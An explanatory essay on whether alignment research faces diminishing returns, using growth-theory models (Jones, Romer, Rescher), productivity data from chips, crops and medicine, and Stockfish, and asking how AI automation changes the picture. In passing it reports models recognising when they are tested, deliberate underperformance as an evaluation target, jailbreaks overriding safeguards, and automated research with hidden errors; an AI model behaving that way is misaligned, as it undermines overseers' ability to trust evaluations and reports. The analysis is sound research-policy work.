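# Diminishing returns to alignment research and the effect of automation

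## What diminishing returns mean for alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Companies, universities and government institutes employ these researchers, and as their numbers grow, funders have to ask whether each new one still adds as much as the earlier ones did. Research has diminishing returns when each extra unit of effort adds less output than the one before. AI systems have begun to do some of the research, so effort could soon grow much faster than the number of people.

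The word "alignment" has several definitions, some of which conflict. Scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's AI systems have, so most researchers concentrate on behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors, therefore gives a working definition of alignment as ensuring that AI behaves as intended.

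### The subareas

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly survey from Arb Research, sorts the field into dozens of agendas. Six broad subareas cover most of what matters for studying returns.

Interpretability researchers study the internals of a trained neural network to try to work out what it computes, for instance by breaking its activity into pieces that match recognisable concepts. Adversarial robustness researchers try to make models behave as intended even when an attacker chooses the input. The best-known attacks are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Safeguards are layers around the model, such as classifiers and monitors, meant to catch jailbreaks and harmful answers while the model is running.

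In alignment training, developers adjust a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that its outputs come closer to what they want. Much of this relies on human judgement, which becomes less reliable as models take on tasks that people cannot easily check. Scalable oversight is the attempt to keep supervision working for such tasks. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

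Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, including whether it deceives people or underperforms on purpose. Agent foundations is the most theoretical of the six. Its researchers look for mathematical and philosophical accounts of agency and decision-making that would still hold for systems far more capable than today's.

### Average and marginal returns

Take an imaginary subarea with 60 open problems, and compare a team of ten researchers with a team of twenty.

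| | 10 researchers | 20 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in year one | 20 | 30 |
| Problems solved in year two | 14 | 15 |
| Total after two years | 34 | 45 |

In year one the larger team averages 1.5 problems per person, but the second ten people add only 10 problems to the total, or 1 each. This is their marginal return, the extra progress that one more unit of effort brings given the effort already spent. Anyone deciding whether to hire those ten people needs to know their marginal return rather than the team's average.

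Averages are easier to calculate, and people do use them by mistake. The post *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* divided an assumed 10 percent chance that alignment researchers avert a disaster by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives an average. A field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000, so the last person to join adds less than the average.

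Two separate causes pull the numbers in the example down. Without them, 20 researcher-years of work would solve 40 problems. Ten people who spread those 20 researcher-years over two years solve 34, because they finish the easy problems first and the rest are harder. Twenty people who do all the work in one year solve only 30, because they also get in each other's way: some of them chase the same idea, or wait for the same computers. Depletion of the easy problems therefore costs 6 problems, and crowding costs another 4. (Growth theorists give crowding and depletion an exponent each, λ and β.)

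Crowding depends on how much effort arrives at once, and time can ease it. *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a project whose funding doubles while its staff stays the same. At first its impact falls well short of doubling, but it comes closer once the project has hired more people. Waiting does not ease depletion. The team of twenty is unchanged in the second year, but its research productivity, meaning progress divided by effort in the same period, halves from 1.5 problems per person to 0.75.

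In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that in a field with many dissimilar problems, total progress should grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources put into it. Suppose a field has about as many problems that take 10 days as problems that take 100 days or 1,000 days, and that the hard ones are worth no more on average than the easy ones. Solving the 100-day problems then takes ten times as much work as solving the 10-day ones, for the same benefit. Over the long run, every doubling of total effort yields roughly the same gain.

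The argument holds up fairly well whether researchers choose their problems perfectly or blindly. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. Researchers work on them in parallel without knowing which are easy. After 1,000 units of effort, the marginal return was about a quarter of what it was after 200, while a logarithm would give a fifth. But the logarithmic approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and it does not apply if one discovery is worth far more than the next best. Alignment is a young field and may depend on a few breakthroughs, so the logarithm is only a reasonable first guess for it.

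### The choice of output unit

Nobody has a list of alignment's open problems that shows which have been solved, so people measure progress with things they can count, such as papers. The choice of measure can determine whether returns appear to diminish. If the twenty researchers in the example each publish two papers a year, they produce 40 papers in both years, so returns measured in papers are constant even though returns measured in problems have halved.

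The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, provides a real example from its tests of safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, says testers found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tried. The number of systems that resisted therefore stayed at zero, but the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a rise from minutes to several hours.

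Which unit is better depends on the attacker. Most casual users will give up long before several hours have passed, so the 40-fold rise is real protection against them. A determined group can easily spare an afternoon, so the flat line describes that threat more accurately. The 40-fold figure comes from one pair of models and one category of request, and UK AISI reports improvement only for certain models and categories. The figure also doesn't include how much work went into the stronger safeguards, so it can't be used on its own to calculate a return on effort.

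Benchmark points have a different defect, which is that the scale ends at 100 percent. *Concave and convex altruism* uses the example of exam grades, where extra study must eventually stop raising the mark because the mark has a maximum. Benchmark scores that flatten near the top may reflect the limits of the test and reveal little about the researchers.

Papers can accumulate without any change in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that scalable oversight has made progress in limited scenarios, but finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using its protocols in production.

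Many funders care in the end about catastrophic risk, and the post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* makes that its unit. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The post offers three toy models of a field of 350 people:

- On a logarithmic curve, where an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, one more person averts 49 microdooms.
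- On a straight line, where growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 points, one more person averts 10.
- If the present 350 people already lower the risk by 10 points between them, the mean is 286 each. A small minority accounts for most of that, and the median person averts 31.

The figure of 286 is an average over people already in the field, so it should not be compared with the other two figures, which are marginal. The gap between 49 and 10 comes entirely from assumptions about the curve and its end points. None of the models uses any measurement of alignment research, and the post calls them extremely naive. Catastrophic risk is probably the right unit for a funder, but it is also the unit furthest from anything researchers can observe.

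### A moving target

Alignment researchers cannot count on solved problems staying solved, as researchers in most sciences can, because the systems they study keep changing. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that current techniques rely on human supervision, and that people will not be able to supervise superhuman models reliably. Evaluations already have a similar problem, because some recent models can recognise that they are being tested. Casper and Mindermann write that this erodes trust in the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that the costs of interpretability may grow faster than model capabilities, which could prevent researchers from fully understanding future systems.

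Suppose that in the second year of the example, a new generation of models reopens 10 problems that the team of twenty had already solved. The team still solves 15 that year, but the total rises by only 5, so an observer who sees just the total would think that returns had collapsed. The net gain of 5 is the relevant number for judging whether the field is keeping up, but the decision to hire another researcher should depend on the 15, since the new models would have reopened the 10 problems anyway.

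Alignment problems sometimes stop being relevant without anyone solving them, which would shorten the list in the example. *How hard a problem is alignment?* reports that its author has become less worried over the past half-decade, partly because of progress in alignment but also because some older concerns do not apply to large language models.

### Thresholds

Partial progress may also be worth less than it looks. A developer might be about to build a system so powerful that it will be safe only if researchers have solved all 60 problems. In that case, the first 45 solutions remove no risk, and the sixtieth removes all of it. Returns fall every year when measured by problems solved, but the reduction in risk stays at zero for a long time and then jumps. *How hard a problem is alignment?* describes a similar situation, with a guess that the work is 10 to 20 percent done and not on track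 to be finished before superintelligence arrives.

Nobody knows where such a threshold lies, and this uncertainty greatly affects the expected value of the work. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number of problems from 1 to 60, each solution adds one-sixtieth to the chance of having done enough, and 45 solutions give a 75 percent chance. Expected risk reduction is then proportional to the number of problems solved, so if each additional unit of research solves fewer problems, it also reduces risk by less. Other beliefs about the threshold give other curves. *Concave and convex altruism* suggests that the curve may be S-shaped, with marginal returns that first rise and then fall.

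The all-or-nothing picture also fits some dangers better than others. It fits misuse poorly, because misuse happens one incident at a time and a safeguard that stops half of the attempts prevents harm today. Casper and Mindermann judge that established methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents. The picture is more plausible for systems far more capable than people, where a single failure might be final. Even there, Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that research that falls short of a solution can still produce evidence of danger, and so help motivate restraint.

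### What depends on the answer

How returns change as effort grows affects where the next researcher, dollar or hour of computing time should go. If returns diminish in every subarea, each unit of effort should go to the subarea where its marginal return is highest, until another subarea overtakes it. As Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* explains, the most important subarea may not be the best place for the next person, because it may already have plenty of people. The field is small enough that a few dozen people could transform one of its smaller subareas. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 full-time technical staff, though commenters thought the true number was higher.

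The rule fails where returns rise before they fall. An agenda that needs two years of groundwork before its first result has a marginal return near zero at the start, so a funder who always looks for the best next step will never fund it. *Concave and convex altruism* recommends asking instead what a project could achieve at full size and what that would cost. Such a project should get either proper funding or none, so small funders have a reason to coordinate.

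Individuals face the same uncertainty. The April 2026 calculator *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* has one input that depends on whether a few key breakthroughs could change the trajectory. Its author saw no way to answer this, so he or she made up a value and let users enter their own.

Automation also lets laboratories spend computing time on AI agents that do alignment research. Carlsmith thinks this matters because human researchers are slow and scarce, and AI capabilities may soon advance at the pace of automated work. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents are likely to produce research that looks compelling but contains undetected systematic errors. If so, counting their results would overstate progress.

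Automation could affect research progress in three ways. It might only speed up the work, so that two years of research takes two months but still solves the same 45 problems. It might raise the curve of progress against effort, so that each unit of effort brings, say, a fifth more progress at every point. Or it might shift the curve, so that returns flatten later or more slowly and the gap between the first and second years' progress narrows.

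## How growth theory models the returns to research effort

Economists who study long-run growth describe both crowding and depletion with a single equation. They call it an idea production function, because it gives the rate of progress from research effort and the knowledge already gained. The usual starting point is the version that Charles Jones published in 1995:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

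- A is the stock of knowledge, or a measure of what that knowledge makes possible, such as the efficiency of a chess program.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, so the left-hand side is growth in proportional terms, for example 5 percent a year.
- I is the research effort at that moment, in people or in money.
- θ (theta) is a constant that depends on the field and on the units.
- λ (lambda) is the duplication exponent. Doubling the researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, so the rate doubles if λ is 1 and rises by 41 percent if λ is 0.5.
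- β (beta) is the depletion exponent. Doubling A divides proportional growth by 2^β, so growth halves if β is 1.

Jones used A for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Economists have since applied the law to particular technologies, including computer hardware, farming and medicine (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, *Estimating Idea Production*, 2024).

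### How Jones departed from Romer

Jones was revising the model in Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), which assumes that the output of new designs is proportional to both the research workforce and the stock of existing designs. This is the Jones law with λ = 1 and β = 0. In Romer's model, ideas never get harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers keeps A growing at a constant percentage rate forever.

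Romer reasoned that engineers today get more done than equally educated engineers of a century ago because they can draw on every design problem solved since then. He did not insist on the exact strength of this effect. He wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result" of the model, and that theory could not settle whether research opportunities were running out.

The two models predict different effects from a larger workforce. Suppose A is growing at 2 percent a year and the number of researchers permanently doubles. In Romer's model, growth rises to 4 percent and stays there, so after 50 years A is 7.1 times its starting value instead of 2.7 times. In Jones's model, growth also rises at first, but it gradually falls back to 2 percent because each advance makes the next one harder. A ends up higher by a fixed factor than it would have been without the doubling.

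*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) makes the long-run growth rate proportional to the growth rate of research effort, so lasting growth requires a workforce that keeps growing. For A itself, the constant of proportionality is the returns parameter r, which equals λ/β. If r is 0.32 and effort grows by 5 percent a year, A grows by 1.6 percent a year.

### What a doubling of effort buys

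A funder usually wants to know what a given level of effort will achieve by a certain date. To find out, hold I constant and collect the terms in A on one side:

A^(β−1) dA = θ I^λ dt

Adding up both sides from the start of the period to its end, T years later, gives

A(T)^β − A(0)^β = β θ I^λ T

If the starting stock A(0) is small compared with the final one, it can drop out. Raising what remains to the power 1/β leaves

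A(T) ≈ (β θ T)^(1/β) × I^(λ/β)

For a fixed period, then, A is roughly proportional to I^r, so doubling effort multiplies A by 2^r. At r = 0.32, a value for the whole US economy, that factor is about 1.25, and doubling A would take 8.7 times the effort. At r = 0.825, a value for chess software, the factor is about 1.77, and doubling A would take 2.3 times the effort. The same factors give the eventual gain in A when a steadily growing field doubles its workforce once.

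The approximation fails in an established field over a short period. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, r is about 0.32. If present effort would raise A by 10 percent over the next few years, doubling the effort would raise it by about 18 percent. The gain nearly doubles, but A ends only 8 percent higher than it would have been. Depletion takes time to have a noticeable effect, so a funder who looks at just a few years could easily miss it.

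The value of r also doesn't show how the effect of adding researchers differs from the effect of adding time. Suppose two fields both have r = 0.5 and start almost from nothing, but λ is 1 and β is 2 in the first, while λ is 0.5 and β is 1 in the second. Doubling the researchers multiplies A by 1.41 in each field. Doubling the time available also multiplies A by 1.41 in the first field, but it multiplies A by 2 in the second, where the main obstacle is crowding rather than depletion. In the second field, adding many researchers late is therefore a poor substitute for starting early.

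Researchers often cannot tell from data which kind of field they are in. Erdil and colleagues explain that when effort and output both grow at steady exponential rates, the data are enough to estimate r but not λ and β separately. Anyone choosing between hiring many alignment researchers now and hiring fewer for longer needs the separate values.

### What lies behind the exponents

Charles Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, attributes a λ below 1 to duplicated work. Estimates of λ can also reflect other effects. If a field hires its most productive people first, later recruits add less, even when their work doesn't overlap with anyone else's. If effort is measured in money, a rapid increase in funding may partly go to higher salaries rather than more research.

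Two opposing forces determine β. Past discoveries help researchers make new ones, an effect Jones calls standing on shoulders. But they also deplete the ideas left to find, which Jones compares to fishing in a pond with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

If β is above 1, the pond effect is the stronger of the two, and each researcher finds fewer new ideas as knowledge accumulates. If β is between 0 and 1, each researcher finds more new ideas, but the stock of knowledge grows by a smaller percentage each year. At β = 0.5, for example, a fourfold increase in A lets each researcher add twice as much per year, but because the stock is four times as large, its percentage growth rate halves. Ideas can therefore get "harder to find" in the economists' sense even while each researcher finds more of them.

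A third influence is the amount of training that each generation of researchers needs. The economist Benjamin Jones, of Northwestern University, called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper. Wladawsky-Berger (2018), in *In an Era of Tech Innovation, Whispers of Declining Research Productivity*, summarises the argument that researchers must learn what is already known before they can add to it, so they may have to study for longer as knowledge grows. If training increases from 5 to 10 years of a 40-year working life, the time left for research falls from 35 years to 30, and the same number of people do 14 percent less research over their careers.

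When I is measured as the number of researchers, these lost years look like a higher β, as if the easy ideas had run out. The two problems need different remedies, because better textbooks can shorten training but cannot replenish the easy ideas. Alignment has a short literature of its own, so the burden is probably lighter there than in physics, although newcomers must also learn machine learning. Romer observes that teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, whereas copying a design costs almost nothing. A trained AI model can also be copied at almost no cost, which is one reason automation could ease the burden.

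### The logarithmic alternative

In his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a different curve, in which the number of first-rate results grows with the logarithm of the total volume of scientific work. Each tenfold increase in volume then adds the same number of first-rate results. Going from 100 papers to 10,000 would only double the total number of first-rate results, while a square-root law would multiply it by ten.

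*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the principle on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. A logarithm fitted both disciplines except in their early phases, where a square root fitted better, and the relation between manpower and first-rate contributors fluctuated considerably. New formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics showed constant or even increasing returns, so the diminishing returns applied to outstanding work, not ordinary output. Alignment is a young field, so the early phases are probably the better comparison, and they suggest that its returns may not yet fall as steeply as a logarithm implies.

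The chance of solving a single problem of unknown difficulty also grows logarithmically with effort, even if progress on it is all or nothing. Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem is solved only once researchers have put in a certain amount of effort, D, and that nobody knows even the order of magnitude of D in advance. As a rough test of whether the difficulty is this uncertain, he suggests checking that no tenfold range has more than about a 30 percent chance of containing D.

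Suppose D lies somewhere between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, and is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges between those limits. Statisticians call this distribution log-uniform, because it is flat on a logarithmic scale. With lower limit x and upper limit y, the chance of success by the time the field has spent z researcher-years is

P(z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Doubling total effort z adds log 2 / log(y/x) to the chance of success, whatever the value of z. Here y/x is 10,000, which is about 13.3 doublings, so each doubling adds 1/13.3, or about 7.5 percentage points. The next table compares this with the power law. Its last column starts at 10,000 researcher-years, where the chance of success is 25 percent.

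| Effort, relative to the start | A at r = 0.32 | A at r = 0.825 | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.56 | 3.14 | 40% |
| 8 | 1.95 | 5.56 | 48% |
| 16 | 2.43 | 9.85 | 55% |

The marginal return is inversely proportional to the effort already spent. An extra 100 researcher-years add about 0.11 percentage points to the chance of success when 10,000 have already been spent, but only about 0.011 points after 100,000. A field that stays at 600 people would take 17 years to accumulate its first 10,000 researcher-years, and another 17 to raise the chance of success by 7.5 points. The next 7.5 points would take 33 years. Twice as many people would halve these times, because the formula depends only on total effort, with no penalty for crowding.

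A funder should hold these probabilities before the work begins and revise them if it fails to produce a solution. If 10,000 researcher-years pass without one, the lowest range is no longer possible, and the next doubling has a 10 percent chance of success instead of 7.5 percent. After a million researcher-years without a solution, the next doubling would have a 30 percent chance.

This encouraging pattern comes from assuming that 10 million researcher-years will certainly be enough. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper limit. Under that distribution, after any amount of failure, the next doubling of effort has the same chance of success as the one before. Both distributions assume that the problem has a solution, and some alignment problems may not have one.

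### When returns increase

Under the power law, returns to effort increase when r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β. At r = 1.2, doubling effort multiplies A by 2.3.

Growth accelerates at constant effort only under a stronger condition. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state it in terms of an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of discovery when A rises by 1 percent and effort does not change. Proportional growth slows if this elasticity is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. In the Jones law the elasticity is 1 − β, so acceleration requires a negative β. In Romer's model it is exactly 1. Cunningham and colleagues add that the elasticity need not be constant, so a field might speed up for a time and then slow.

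New research tools could cause such a spurt. If interpretability researchers found a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internals, people working on evaluations and training could test ideas much faster. A sudden jump in progress is weaker evidence of increasing returns. Erdil and colleagues show that the open-source chess engine Stockfish improved sharply in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. This raised A once, but returns would be increasing only if it also helped later developers improve the program faster.

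Researchers can combine old ideas in a vast number of ways, and some economists have argued from this that ideas cannot run out. Jones gives the example of 20 steps in making a chip, which can go in about 10^18 different orders. Someone who had tried one order every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them. This shows that untested combinations are plentiful, but not that many of them are useful. Jones also repeats a question attributed to the economist George Akerlof about how many such combinations are as unappealing as chicken ice cream.

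Returns can also increase at small scales, if a field needs a critical mass. In Romer's model, an economy with too little human capital, meaning education and skill, may not grow at all, because research pays too little to draw skilled people away from producing goods. Small research groups can have a more practical problem, which is that they lack a skill they need. Three theorists with nobody to run large experiments may gain far more from a fourth colleague who can run them than their average output would suggest. In the terms of the law, λ is above 1 until the group has the skills it needs, and falls below 1 later as people begin to duplicate each other's work.

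A smooth logarithm would also be wrong around thresholds. Cotton-Barratt imagines a task that combines a puzzle of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of predictable, repetitive work. The chance of success stays at zero for the first 999 units, then starts to climb. If researchers also know a slow method that is sure to work after 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps to certainty at that point.

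Growth theorists also use "increasing returns" in a sense that has little to do with how hard ideas are to find. Romer describes a firm that spends 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive and makes enough drives each year to store 2 trillion megabytes. With 20,000 hours, its engineers could have designed a 30-megabyte drive. Doubling the design effort multiplies each drive's capacity by only 1.5, so the research itself has diminishing returns. But if the firm also doubles its factories and workers, its yearly output rises to 6 trillion megabytes. Output triples because all the factories can use the same better design.

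Alignment methods have this property too. Once researchers find a training method that works, developers can use it in many models, for millions of users, without inventing it again. The value of a discovery can therefore rise as AI spreads, even while the next discovery gets harder to make.

### What is hard to carry over to alignment

The most doubtful step is choosing a measure for A. Any empirical study needs some measure of ideas, according to an OECD essay, but the Jones law also requires one that can keep growing in percentage terms. Erdil and colleagues suggest using the law where exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponential growth in A. The number of transistors on a chip qualifies, since it has doubled about every two years for half a century.

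Chess strength is usually measured in Elo ratings, in which a fixed gap in points means a fixed advantage. The growth model needs a measure that can double repeatedly, which Elo ratings do not provide. For Stockfish, a gain of 99 points is worth about as much as doubling the program's computing power, and Erdil and colleagues use this relation to convert ratings into software efficiency. At r = 0.825, doubling research effort multiplies efficiency by 1.77, which is equivalent to gaining 82 Elo points.

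A power law and a logarithmic law can describe the same progress. If A is proportional to I^r, then log A equals r log I plus a constant. Returns that follow a power law when measured in efficiency are therefore logarithmic when measured in Elo points. This causes no trouble in chess, because everyone can agree on how to convert between the two measures.

Alignment research has no agreed way to convert its results into a measure of progress. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 8 percent of tests, and that two research projects of equal cost reduce this first to 4 percent and then to 2 percent. Returns are diminishing if progress is measured by the share of good behaviour, which rises from 92 to 96 to 98 percent, but increasing if it is measured by the average number of tests per failure, which rises from 12.5 to 25 to 50. Which measure is more useful depends on how much harm a single failure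 can do.

The expert time needed to break a safeguard is probably alignment's closest equivalent to chess efficiency, because it can keep doubling. UK AISI measured a 40-fold rise, or 5.3 doublings. But this measure covers only safeguards, and there is no obvious way to convert those doublings into an equivalent amount of progress in interpretability or agent foundations.

Effort is difficult to define as well. Erdil and colleagues ask whether the input to computer chess is the number of people working on the leading engines or on game-playing programs anywhere. The narrower group often grows faster in a new field because it starts from a smaller base. Alignment has the same problem, since general machine-learning research and computing power for experiments also contribute to progress. If A grew by 20 percent a year while the number of alignment specialists grew by 40 percent, r would appear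 to be 0.5. If effort were instead measured by the size of the wider research community that contributed, and that grew by only 20 percent, r would appear to be 1.

The Jones law also treats knowledge as permanent, while new AI models can make old alignment results obsolete. One can add this to the equation by supposing that a constant share δ of A loses its use each year:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ − δ

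With constant effort, A now stops growing when new discoveries only just replace the losses, whereas in the original law it would have kept rising, though ever more slowly. The level at which it stops is proportional to I^r, so at r = 0.32 a field that doubles its staff raises that level by about 25 percent. If AI developers also release new models more often, δ rises, which lowers the level. At λ = 1, doubling δ would cancel the gain from doubling the staff.

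Finally, λ may vary across alignment problems. Some researchers argue that the central problems are hard to work on in parallel, which would mean a low λ for the work that matters most. An average across the field, dominated by experiments that many teams can run side by side, would then overstate what a large and sudden increase in effort could achieve.

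## Long-run measurements of research productivity in other fields

Alignment research is too young to have a long record of effort and results, but there are decades of data on both for chips, crops and medicines. Economists have used these data to estimate how quickly research gets harder. The best-known study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which reports falling research productivity in almost every field it covers.

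Bloom and colleagues tested the assumption in Romer's model that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a fixed percentage rate. They therefore defined research productivity as a technology's yearly percentage growth divided by the number of researchers working on it. If a field doubles its number of researchers and still grows by 5 percent a year, its research productivity has halved.

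### How they measured effort and results

The figures below come from the 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, which has the same title as the published article but slightly different numbers. For most fields, they divide research spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree to get the "effective number of researchers", meaning the number of such people the money could have hired. This measure includes spending on equipment and gives less weight to less talented recruits, who presumably earn less.

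They also set the duplication exponent λ to 1, assuming no loss from crowding. They argue that pay already reflects differences in talent, and that crowding should matter less when a field grows gradually. The second argument would be weak for alignment if large numbers of AI agents joined the field within a year or two.

For computer chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats progress as a steady 35 percent a year, which matches Moore's law, the doubling of transistor numbers every two years. It adds up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate the semiconductor share of the budget at conglomerates such as IBM. Effective researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. If λ, the exponent on research input, were 0.75 instead of 1, the fall would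 be about ninefold.

For crops, the measure of progress is the growth in yield per acre over the following five years, smoothed to remove the effects of weather. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew about 1.5 percent a year on average. Between 1969 and 2009, the effective number of researchers working on corn seed rose 23-fold. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection reduces the rise to 5.3-fold.

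Medicine was harder to measure because spending figures for individual diseases are scarce. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by the number of scientific publications about a disease, and progress by the years of life saved by falling death rates. They also compared drug companies' research spending with the number of new drugs approved by US regulators. Drug research effort rose ninefold from 1970, while approvals per year showed little trend until a late increase.

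To check whether these cases were unusual, Bloom and colleagues looked at companies listed on US stock markets, using sales growth as the measure of progress. Among the 469 firms they could follow for three decades, research productivity fell by an average factor of 9.2, though it rose in 12 percent of them. These firms are a select group because the researchers left out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, but the decline remained large when they relaxed that rule. Sales can also grow or stall for reasons unrelated to research.

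For the whole US economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Slower economic growth accounts for less than a factor of 2 of that fall, and the rise in effort accounts for the rest.

The next table gives the rates of change. Some cells have two figures. For crops, the first counts only seed research and the second adds crop protection. For diseases, the first counts all publications and the second counts only clinical trials. The last column is 1/β, which equals the returns parameter r when λ is 1.

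| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9%, −6.2% | 7.2, 4.5 | 0.14, 0.22 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3%, −4.4% | 6.3, 3.8 | 0.16, 0.26 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4%, +1.3% | 2.5, −0.9 | 0.40, none |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1%, −3.3% | 6.8, 3.7 | 0.15, 0.27 |
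| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | | |
| Cancer, all types | 1975–2006 | −0.6%, −5.1% | | |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −6.8%, −10.1% | | |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7%, −7.2% | | |
| Firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.91 |

Research productivity has declined at similar rates in chips and the US economy, but their values of r are very different. Each 1 percent increase in research effort went with about 5 percent more transistors, compared with 0.3 percent more productivity in the economy as a whole. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because effort grew quickly, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that effort grew because demand for better chips was so strong. A funder who looked only at the rate of decline would conclude that chips were the worse investment, even though extra effort there had much higher returns.

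The productivity of cancer research rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then declined. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial fell from more than 8 in 1985 to just over 1 in 2006. Alignment research could still be in a similar early phase, in which better tools and concepts arrive faster than the easy problems run out.

### Disputes about the measure of effort

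In 2021 Alexey Guzey and colleagues criticised the choice of input measures. According to Erdil and colleagues, Guzey's group argued that the findings do not hold under reasonable changes to those measures, especially for Moore's law.

Bloom and colleagues tried several measures of research productivity for chips. The most conservative, which counts only the share of each firm's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors, gives an 8-fold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall. But Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so its spending was bound to grow much faster than the total. This would be true even if some companies, including Intel, also got worse at finding ideas, a possibility raised on the blog Nintil. The headline figure, an 18-fold fall, doesn't depend on Intel in this way.

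Dividing the growth in transistor numbers by the growth in effort gives an r of about 7.3 on the most conservative measure of effort and 2.6 for Intel alone, so the choice of input changes the estimate almost threefold. On every measure, though, effort had to grow substantially to keep transistor numbers growing at a steady percentage rate.

Ideas from outside a field can also distort the results. A discovery in materials science might improve chips without appearing in any chip maker's budget. Bloom and colleagues reply that such help would make research productivity look higher. It could explain a fall only if it was greater in the early years, and they know of no evidence that it was.

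Erdil and colleagues found a more serious problem when they reanalysed the data for the US economy. From 1948 to 2014, research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year and productivity by 1.41 percent. Dividing productivity growth by the growth in research effort gives an r of 0.27. When they fitted a version of the Jones law that allows for random fluctuations, they estimated r at 0.245.

The value of r hardly changed, but the fit could not reliably separate λ from β. The number of researchers and the level of productivity both rose so smoothly that their correlation was 0.974. For that purpose, the 67 years of data held about as much information as three independent observations. The best estimates were 1.33 for λ and 5.42 for β, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51.

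The data don't rule out a λ of zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that extra researchers had no effect on growth. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 random resamples of the data, 6 produced a negative λ, implying that extra researchers slowed progress. Without those 6, the median r was 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056.

This is weak evidence that researchers made no difference, because a test with so little information could easily miss a large effect. But anyone who uses an r of 0.25 needs some other basis for believing that research drives growth. The same problem would arise in alignment if staff, computing budgets and safety scores all rose steadily together.

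### Software

Chess software provides better data because effort and results did not rise and fall together. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform on which developers try out changes to Stockfish. They had 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency between 2013 and 2024.

Erdil and colleagues estimate a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.825 (standard error 0.15). Returns probably diminish, though an r of 1 is still plausible. Doubling the number of tests would raise the rate of progress by about 31 percent. A λ of zero fits significantly worse this time (p = 0.004). However, developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, which would make testing look more or less effective than it is. Erdil and colleagues could not find a way to correct for this.

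Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and its testing by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.825. This method works best when effort and output have settled into steady growth. At the fitted value, 23 percent annual growth in testing would eventually support only 19 percent annual growth in efficiency, so Stockfish was improving much faster than it could have sustained. Alignment is also a young field, and dividing its growth rates over a few years could produce the same kind of overestimate.

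The low λ for Stockfish agrees with earlier work in economics. Erdil and colleagues cite two meta-analyses by Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira. The first found that returns diminish only weakly as the stock of knowledge grows. The second found that returns diminish fairly strongly as the amount of simultaneous research effort increases, which suggests that researchers have trouble working in parallel.

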